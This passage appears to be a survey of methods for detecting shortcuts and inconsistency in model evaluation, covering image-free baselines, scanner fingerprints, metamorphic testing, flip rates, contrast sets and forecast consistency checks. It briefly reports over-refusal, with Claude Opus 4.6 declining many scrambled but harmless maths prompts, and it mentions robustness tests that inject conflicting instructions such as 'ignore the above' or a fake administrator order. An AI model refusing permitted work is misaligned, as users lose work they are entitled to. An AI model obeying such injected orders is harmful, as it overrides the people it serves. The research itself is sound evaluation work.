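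To find the source of GPT-5's advantage, Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Its score without the image fell to 20.0%, while its score with the image rose to 90.9%. The original combination of options had evidently helped it guess. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses a more systematic design to locate such clues, comparing scores on the options alone, the options with the question, the options with the image, and all three together.

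*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that they kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. These ratios include lucky guesses. On one medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Subtracting the 20 points expected from random guessing from each score lowers the ratio to 52%.

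The prompt also affects the score. GPT-5.1 scored higher when it received the question without the image and without any notice than when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess. Without that notice, models often described an image that didn't exist. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that the diagnoses three leading models invented in this way depended on how the patient's demographics were described.

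Asadi and colleagues recommend removing every question that any of the tested models can answer without the image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Much of that loss could be due to luck, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) raises the same objection to such counts.

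The filtered scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the questions left in a microscopy benchmark, less than the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had removed every question the model answered correctly without the image, so whenever the model gave the same answer with the image, it was wrong. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

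A low score without the image doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because the model may not have learned them yet. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose looking for shortcuts by cross-validation. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat with each of the other parts held out.

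| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice (spatial reasoning in videos) | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (university-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and MMStar look equally safe before training, but VSI-Bench contains far more patterns that a model can learn. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". Training on MMMU's questions did not improve accuracy, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of them correctly without the image, probably from general knowledge. Rebalancing the answers would therefore help with VSI-Bench but not with MMMU.

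### Recognising the device instead of the disease

A tester can cut the object out of a photograph and train a classifier on the background alone. This is harder with a medical scan, because the signs of disease and the marks left by the scanner share the same pixels. The tester can instead train a model to identify which scanner produced the image. If the model succeeds, a diagnostic model could use the same marks as a shortcut.

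*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The team had scans of 295 people, 153 of them with peripheral artery disease, from two devices of the same commercial model. They first corrected the images for known differences between the devices, such as broken sensors. A network still identified the device perfectly (an AUC of 1.0) in 64 people whose scans were not used in training. Given only a square of tissue 3 millimetres wide, it had an AUC of 0.98 with six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

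They then trained networks to diagnose the disease. Each training set had 96 people, half of whom were ill, and each device supplied half of the 96. The sets differed only in how the ill people were divided between the devices. When they were divided equally, the network's accuracy did not differ significantly between devices, although 16 test subjects per subgroup are too few to rule out a moderate difference. When three-quarters of the ill people came from one device and three-quarters of the healthy people from the other, the network did well only on test sets with a similar or stronger imbalance. When all the ill people came from one device, the network's diagnosis depended entirely on the device.

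The disease was much harder to recognise (AUC about 0.77) than the device, which made the model more likely to rely on the shortcut. The two machines were also different versions of the same device model, so the marks that distinguish identical machines may be fainter.

### Swapping instead of deleting

The device was easy to identify in all of these experiments, but the diagnostic network relied on it only when it helped to predict the disease. Likewise, a high hypothesis-only score shows that the data permit a shortcut, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses it, because the hypothesis-only classifier is a different model. Deleting the premise from the full model's input tests the right model, but the input is unlike any it was trained on, so its answer may reveal little about how it normally works.

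Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, avoid both problems with the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. For sentence pairs, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary pairs and keep those that it labels "entailment" or "contradiction".
2. Replace each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. "The other men were shuffled around" might now follow "The dog barked", and the right answer becomes "neutral".
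3. Count how often the model's answer changes, using five random premises for each hypothesis.

If M(p, h) is the model's answer to premise p and hypothesis h, and p′ is the new premise, then

attentiveness = P(M(p′, h) ≠ M(p, h) | M(p, h) ≠ neutral)

A model that ignores the premise scores 0.

Twelve models trained on MNLI scored between 46.9% and 81.8%, so they often kept their answer when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. Scores were at least 97% on RTE, a smaller collection of sentence pairs with weaker hypothesis-only clues. In reading comprehension, partial-input models beat chance by 32 to 71 points, but models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the question and passage no longer matched. A strong partial-input baseline is therefore a poor guide to how the full model behaves.

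Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to attentiveness. As GPT-3 received more worked examples from MNLI in its prompt, its accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

The test relies on a random swap changing the right answer. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples from each dataset by hand and found that the right answer had changed in 92% to 100% of them. They dropped SNLI because "neutral" was right for only 70% of its swapped pairs. SNLI's captions describe similar scenes, so two random sentences about "a man" can contradict each other. The test also omits every pair that the model labelled "neutral" before the swap.

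A high score can also be misleading. A model that answers "neutral" whenever two sentences share few words would score almost perfectly, but it would fail HANS. Adding randomly swapped pairs to the training data raised one model's attentiveness on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its accuracy, but the model may only have learned to recognise unrelated sentences.

Swapping part of an input can also change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to that part's content. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), thirteen models were told to ignore an accompanying image and decide whether a phrase was literal or figurative. Images that matched the correct reading changed 20.5% of their answers, and images that showed the opposite reading changed 19.4%.

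Lotfinia and colleagues control for this with two kinds of swap. They replaced each chest X-ray with another patient's, once with the same right answer and once with the opposite one. A model that recognises the finding should change its answer only in the second case. The last two columns show how many of its originally correct answers each model changed:

| Model | Accuracy on all 2,548 questions | Changed, same right answer | Changed, opposite right answer |
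|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often under both swaps, so they didn't follow the finding. The other three models used the image but kept about half of their correct answers when they should have changed them.

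Removing the X-ray without replacing it would have given a different impression of Qwen, which kept 64.3% of its correct answers in that test. When the team substituted a photograph of a cat, every answer the three image-using models gave was "no", so they kept only the correct answers that had been "no".

To find out which part of the X-ray mattered, the team blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. A black rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed 5.6%, 3.0% and 9.8%, so the marked region mattered more than an arbitrary one. Most correct answers still didn't change when the marked region was hidden, partly because some X-rays had a second one that stayed visible. But even in X-rays with only one, the models kept more than 60% of their correct answers. The right answer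 was "yes" in all these cases, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would often be right even with the finding hidden.

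## Consistency across related inputs

The X-ray swaps compared pairs of each model's answers instead of checking each answer alone. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. It relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the answers to related inputs should compare. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

### How a metamorphic test works

A test has four steps:

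1. Take any input, labelled or not. This is the *source input*.
2. Change it in a stated way to produce a *follow-up input*.
3. Run the model on both, with the same instructions.
4. Compare the two outputs with the metamorphic relation, and report a violation if they don't fit it.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication, where f is the model:

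R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In a paraphrase test, the left side holds when x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and the right side holds when the two outputs agree.

The same team built a testing tool, which *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) illustrates with a short passage that defines a cirque as the area in which a glacier forms. The question is "What geological features formed by glaciers?", and the model must use only the passage and write "unknown" if it can't answer. The relation being tested is that extra spaces should not change the answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces, so the tool reported a violation.

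The tool could run without a known correct answer, but it couldn't identify which answer was wrong. The error isn't obvious here, because "cirque" is factually true: glaciers do carve cirques. But the passage doesn't contain this fact, so the correct answer under the instructions is "unknown".

Many relations require the same answer, for example after a paraphrase, a reordering of sentences or a change in capitalization. Others require a predictable change. Negating a statement should reverse a true-or-false answer. If a patient's chest pain goes from mild to severe, a triage model should not rate the case as less urgent. CheckList includes invariance tests for the first kind of relation and directional tests for the second. A few relations involve more than two inputs. If a model classifies one sentence as implying a second and the second as implying a third, it should not classify the first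 as contradicting the third.

Testers need relations that require the output to change as well as relations that require it to stay the same, because a model that gives the same answer to every input satisfies all of the second kind. They also have to check that a relation suits the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't change the meaning of a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a review may rightly raise its sentiment score. Negating the second sentence of a pair turns an entailment into a contradiction but usually leaves a neutral pair neutral.

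### Results from LLMORPH

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that state metamorphic relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 different relations. LLMORPH implements 36 of them. The team ran it on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which are now several generations old. The models answered questions about a passage, compared sentence pairs, rated sentiment, and named the relation between two people or things in a text.

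Over 561,267 test executions, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2. It varied much more from one relation to another:

| Change to the input | Expected effect on the answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% |
| Extra spaces | None | 12% |
| Sentences in a different order | None | 14% |
| Paraphrase | None | 17% |
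| Added negation | A different answer | 27% |
| Two names swapped in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | The opposite relation | 80% |

The first row is a control in which the models received the same text twice, and their two answers still differed one time in ten. The rows cover different mixes of tasks, so subtracting one from another only roughly estimates an edit's effect, but the extra spaces seem to have caused very few additional mismatches.

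### False alarms

A reported failure can also be a fault in the test. Cho and colleagues checked up to three violations by hand for each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% of those checked to be genuine. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Their paper gives the number checked as 967 in its method and results but 937 in its introduction, and the later paper on the tool repeats 937. The higher figure fits the design, which allowed at most 972 checks (108 pairings of task and relation × 3 models × 3 violations).

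The most common cause was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. The team used Hermes 2 to make the more complex edits. Asked to misspell a word in a question about Chile, it changed "capital" to "apitpul". If the model under test answers a question that garbled differently, that is hardly a fault in the model.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMORPH uses a similarity score to decide whether two free-form answers mean the same thing, and the score often failed to match "unknown" with a longer phrase that meant the same. This caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In naming relations, 24% of the false alarms arose because more than one answer was right. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Comparing the outputs caused no problems for sentence pairs because they have only three possible labels.

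Repeating a test doesn't remove the most common kind of false alarm, in which a bad transformation garbles the question. Cho and colleagues ran each failing test ten times in total. Because the question is garbled in every run, 46% of these false alarms recurred in all ten, compared with 21% of the violations they had judged genuine.

### Comparison with labelled tests

The four datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to each source input was right. The approximate shares of all tests were:

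| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The metamorphic test flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers overall, and it did even worse in question answering, flagging about 3 of every 24. A model that misreads a passage will often misread a paraphrase of it in the same way. In the relation-naming task, but not the others, the labels include only one acceptable answer per example, so they overstate the number of errors.

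In another 11% of tests, the source answer was right but the metamorphic relation failed. A labelled test of the source inputs would have passed all of these. Some are false alarms, but in the rest the model gave a wrong answer to a slightly different version of the source question. Metamorphic tests are therefore a good way to find extra errors in unlabelled text, but a low failure rate is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

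### Flip rates and random variation

When two related inputs should get the same answer, testers usually report the *flip rate*, the share of input pairs on which the answer changes. Language models normally pick each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so an answer can change even when the input stays the same.

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 95% of the time and another answer 5% of the time. Two runs on the same input disagree if the first gives the common answer and the second the rare one, or the other way round:

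0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

With more possible answers, whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected disagreement is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

If every question in a test were like this one, a flip rate of 9.5% after an edit would be no evidence that the edit had any effect. If the edit lowers the probability of the common answer from 95% to 90%, the flip rate becomes 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%, and only the extra 4.5 points are due to the edit. With 100 pairs in each condition, the standard error of that difference is also about 4.5 points. The tester would need about 400 pairs in each condition for the difference to reach two standard errors.

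Testers don't know these probabilities in advance, so they run the unchanged inputs repeatedly and measure how often the answers disagree. They can also reduce the noise by comparing majority answers. With three runs per input, the disagreement in this example falls from 9.5% to 1.4%. But most users get a single run, so majority answers understate the inconsistency they would see.

The same correction helps with the LLMORPH results. On a question with two possible answers, random sampling alone can make two runs disagree at most half the time on average. Cho and colleagues found that 38% of the failing tests failed in at least nine of ten runs, which would rarely happen by chance on such questions. Another 31% failed in four runs or fewer, and many of those could be noise.

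Studies also count flips differently. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines two flip rates. If one of a question's four paraphrases changes the answer, the question-level rate for that question is 100% and the pair-level rate is 25%. A model that randomly gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, regardless of phrasing, would have a pair-level rate of 9.5% and a question-level rate of 22.6%.

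If labels are available, it helps to know the direction of the flips. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separately measures how often right answers become wrong and how often wrong answers become right. If eight answers flip in each direction, accuracy stays the same even though sixteen answers have changed.

A flip rate above random variation may reflect a model's sensitivity to any rewording, rather than to the meaning of the edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the answers flipped 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. In another experiment, two Llama models answered triage questions about edited patient descriptions. The effect of the edit exceeded the variation between repeated runs for 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but for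 12 of those 14 it did not significantly exceed the effect of a paraphrase that changed about as much of the text.

Longer edits cause more flips. On one triage question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. Paraphrases are an imperfect control, though, because rewording a medical case can shift its meaning, which raises the baseline flip rate and can hide a real effect.

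Flip rates can also miss changes. If the software always takes the most probable answer, it won't flip when that answer's probability falls from 95% to 85%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the probabilities directly, but many companies don't reveal them.

### Graded changes and newer models

Stronger models now handle typos, formatting changes and paraphrases well. The remaining failures come mostly from larger changes and questions that a model should reject.

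Applying the same kind of change at increasing strength can locate these failures. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) did this with 100 grade-school maths problems. A language model produced altered versions at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks removed those that had changed the problem by mistake, leaving 4,473 tests. The table shows the first level at which each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. A dash means it never did.

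| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding with background detail | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The conflicting instructions ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake order from an administrator. These failures are harder to judge than the others because a user who writes "ignore the above" may mean it, whereas a wrong sum after a typing error is clearly a fault.

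Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable, so that the right response was to object. The models scored 92% to 95% when the problem lacked essential information. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models scored only 7% to 8%, because they usually did the arithmetic anyway and returned a number. Phi-4 mini, the weakest of the four on the original problems, scored 47% on these problems. These figures are less certain than those for problems with a numerical answer, because GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested, graded the responses, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones.

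Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much more drastic changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They reversed the letters of each word, interleaved two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag, and in nearly every case told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across 13 such changes. It fell by 47% and 53% for two smaller models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B.

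The layout could still affect a strong model's score. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. Its safety filters had possibly misclassified them as attacks. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make it look as bad at mathematics as Nemotron-7B. The test also counted answers that exceeded the length limit as wrong, so some of the losses may reflect the extra work of decoding the prompts.

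In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) changed the stories in maths problems but kept the numbers, calculations and answers. In one problem, a plague that infects people became a rumour that spreads. Across 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points after a paraphrase and 4.0 points after a change of story. Applying the same method to GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, two collections of problems that other researchers had already altered, brought the total loss to 8.3 and 13.5 points respectively.

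The losses from new stories probably overestimate sensitivity to wording. Singh and colleagues filtered out many versions that three reference models all got right, so the remaining ones were harder. Some versions also require an extra step. One new version of a shopping problem states that the shopper had $11 left, while another gives the remainder as 1% of $1,100. A model that fails only the version with the percentage may have trouble with percentages.

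### Answers that nobody can check yet

Metamorphic relations are most useful when no labels exist, either because people can't judge the answers or because the events haven't happened yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies these relations to chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, plays better than any human, so a person can't reliably say whether its evaluation of a position is right. But if the two players swap positions on a mirrored board, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same. Evaluations range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and the swap changed them by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns shouldn't change the evaluation either, but it did so by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 artificial positions, and by more than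 0.5 in 0.09%.

Large errors were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Legal decisions may have no agreed right answer, but a longer criminal record should not make bail easier to get. GPT-3.5 sometimes became more likely to grant bail when Fluri and colleagues added crimes to a suspect's record.

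With forecasts, the laws of probability supply the relations. The probabilities of an event A and its opposite must sum to 1:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.6 that it won't, and trades at those prices. A trader sells it two contracts, one that pays $1 if the bill passes and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not the bill passes, for a profit of $0.20. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1, the trader would buy both contracts instead.

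Other relations require a model's forecasts to follow a certain order. For example, a model should not give Argentina a higher chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup than of getting through the group stage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often broke such rules, for example by forecasting that sports records would get worse from one year to the next.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the trader's profit into a general measure of inconsistency. In their version, the trader deals with an automated market whose prices move with each trade, which reduces the profit. If the model gives A the probability p and not-A the probability q, the guaranteed profit is

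V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.041. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 away from 1, but they score 0.057 because an error of that size matters more when a forecast is close to 0 or 1.

By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites and 52% on questions written from news articles. It failed about as often when the second question only paraphrased the first. These figures include random variation, because the model answered each question in a separate run.

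### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues used questions whose outcomes they knew but which were decided after the models' training data ended. This let them compare consistency with accuracy for a range of models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

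The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score. A positive number means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Measure | Forecasting websites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

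The conditional check uses three forecasts: the chance of A, the chance of B if A happens, and the chance of both. The product of the first two should equal the third. This check was the best single predictor of accuracy on questions from the forecasting websites and close to the best on the news questions. The negation check was unreliable because the more consistent models were slightly less accurate on the news questions.

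The last row shows that part of the link comes from general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The number of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always predicting 50%. The highest of the ten checks' correlations is also likely to be partly luck, although the conditional check did well on both sets of questions.

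Forecasts can also be consistent without reflecting any knowledge of the world. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a study of a model that sorts items into three classes, notes that a model could pass all of the study's checks by always assigning a probability of 1/3 to each class and 2/3 to its negation. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove one type of inconsistency, the forecasts became more consistent in that respect, but neither their accuracy nor their results on other checks reliably improved. Training for accuracy may improve consistency to some extent, however. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model only on the outcomes of its forecasts also made the forecasts more consistent.

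Forecasts from newer models still contradict each other. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions. They had another model write the related questions, and a third check removed those that didn't fit. They reviewed a sample of 150 groups of related questions by hand and found no mistakes, so false alarms caused by faulty questions should be uncommon. The average squared difference between P(A) + P(not A) and 1 was 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.22, slightly more than in the example with two forecasts of 0.6.

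Removing a contradiction doesn't reveal which forecast was wrong. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts contradict each other, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Moving both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the adjustment makes it wrong.

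Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reconciling the forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in order violations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest numerical adjustment | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs on each question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Model trained to reconcile them, with the original reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |

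Two of the methods removed every violation of this kind, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten runs removed about half of the violations without comparing related questions, so a good part of the inconsistency was random variation between runs. The trained model was the most accurate only when it could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

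## Changing one feature at a time

When a model fails a consistency test, the test can't show which part of the edit changed its answer. Suppose a model rates a film review as negative and a paraphrase of it as positive. The paraphrase may be shorter, use rarer words, leave out an actor's name and turn "not boring" into "gripping". Any of these differences could have changed the rating. A *minimal edit* narrows down the cause by changing one chosen feature and nothing else. If replacing only the actor's name changes the rating, the model relies on the name.

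As with metamorphic relations, testers need both minimal edits that keep the right answer and ones that change it. A model with the shortcut described earlier, which treats the name "Spielberg" as a sign of praise, labels the review "A dull film from Spielberg" positive. Changing "Spielberg" to "Lee" leaves the right answer negative, so the output should stay the same, but the model switches to negative. Changing "dull" to "gripping" makes the right answer positive, so the output should change, but it stays positive.

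### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed that dataset builders should also edit test examples slightly so that the right answer changes. An example usually gets one to five edited versions, which form a *contrast set*. In one case, a model sees two photographs and a true sentence stating that two chow dogs of similar colour are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false. Nearly all the wording stays the same, including any accidental patterns, so a model that depends on those patterns will tend to repeat its answer.

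Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model on each. They also measured *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Original and all edits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
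| Judging whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Putting two events in order | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Checking a sentence against two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last task concerns sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks". If the ending becomes "with great urgency", "with" belongs to "demanded". Each set has one original and one edit. If the model's errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.647 × 0.460 = 30% of the sets, but it did so in only 17.3%. A model that always attached "with" to the same word would get exactly one version right in each set, so its consistency would be zero. This model was evidently closer to that than its accuracy suggests. For film reviews, the same calculation gives 79%, almost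 the measured figure, so there is no such sign of a fixed preference.

Models could also score lower on edited examples because those examples are harder. To check, the researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 pairs of original and edited questions in each of four datasets. Their score fell by only 0.4 points on the edited film reviews. On Quoref, a set of reading questions about who did what, their score fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so greater difficulty may account for nearly half of the model's loss there.

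They wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers, because edits chosen to defeat one model may not test another fairly. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes. A failure on these edits shows that the model has the wrong rule near that example. A pass is weaker evidence, since a few edits can't cover every way the example might change.

### Counterfactually augmented data

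For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers make similar edits for both training and testing. The workers revised film reviews so that the opposite rating applied, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

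A simple classifier that gives each word a weight, trained on 1,707 of the original reviews, got 80.0% of the original test reviews right but only 51.0% of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.2%. The simple classifiers had learned to treat words such as "horror" as signs of a bad review and words such as "romantic" as signs of a good one. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so when the training data includes both versions of every review, each word appears about equally often with good and bad ratings, and the correlation disappears.

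For sentence pairs from SNLI, workers rewrote the first sentence of each pair twice, once to make each of the other two labels correct, and left the second sentence unchanged. A model given only the second sentence must therefore give the same answer for the original pair and both revisions. It will be wrong on both revisions if it was right on the original, and right on exactly one if it was wrong on the original. Kaushik and colleagues' model of this kind was right on 69.0% of the original pairs, so it should be right on (100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5% of the revised ones. They measured 15.4%. BERT, which was given both sentences, fell from 90.4% on the original pairs to 54.3% on the revised ones.

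Part of these losses may come from the editing itself. The simple classifier also failed in the other direction. When trained on revised reviews, it scored 91.2% on revised reviews but 58.3% on originals. BERT could learn to tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The revisions therefore have a distinct style, and a model may do badly on them partly because that style is unfamiliar. The choice of the smallest edit also depends partly on who makes it. When two workers revised the same review, they both changed only about a quarter of the places that either of them changed.

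### How UNMASK finds suspicious features

Human editors are slow, and a tester still has to choose which feature to edit. The UNMASK pipeline, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, uses language models to choose the features and make the edits. For MNLI, GPT-4o read 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One pattern returns true when the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no".

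The rules have to be code because language models are less reliable at checking whether a feature is present. Qwen3-32B gave a different answer from the code on about 15% of checks that involved combined or negated conditions. The code can be wrong too, so Qwen compared each rule with its description and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After faulty rules were repaired and duplicates removed, 172 of the 625 proposed rules remained.

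The next stage looks for rules that correlate with a label. Suppose a dataset has only twelve sentence pairs:

| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" present | 3 | 1 |
| "Never" absent | 1 | 7 |

The odds of a contradiction are 3 to 1 with the word and 1 to 7 without it. The *odds ratio* is the first divided by the second:

odds ratio = (3/1) / (1/7) = 21

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link, so 21 is very high, but it comes from only twelve pairs. *Fisher's exact test* calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least this lopsided, given the same row and column totals. There are 495 ways to pick which four of the twelve pairs contain "never". Of these, 32 include exactly three of the four contradictions and one includes all four, so the probability is 33/495, or 6.7%, which is too high to rule out chance. If every cell were ten times as large,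 the odds ratio would still be 21, but the probability would be less than one in a billion.

With 172 rules and three labels, UNMASK ran 516 such tests. If it accepted every result with a probability below 5%, about 26 would pass even if no rule had any link to any label. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to about 5%. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one, at position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/516, and accepts that result and all those before it. Here it lowered the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.004.

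Each rule also had to pass again on the 30% of sentence pairs that the pipeline had set aside, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. UNMASK then dropped rules that were true of nearly every pair with a given label or predicted the label poorly, merged rules that tended to be true of the same pairs, and kept the ten with the best overall scores. The negation feature with the odds ratio of 2.86, for example, is a rule that lists 21 words, including "never", "not" and "mustn't".

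Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights. A language model classified eight of the ten resulting features as matches to the original list.

### How UNMASK tests whether a model relies on them

All ten features correlate with a label in the data. The pipeline first applies the edge-case screen described earlier, which uses pairs where the label correlated with a feature is wrong. BERT and RoBERTa both gave that wrong label unusually often for all ten features, so the screen eliminated none of them.

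In the decisive stage, GPT-4o makes minimal edits to a sentence pair so that the rule becomes false but the relation between the sentences, and therefore the right answer, stays the same. The code checks that the feature is gone. Qwen then labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and the pipeline rejects the edit if the two labels differ. GPT-4o gets feedback on rejected edits and tries again a limited number of times.

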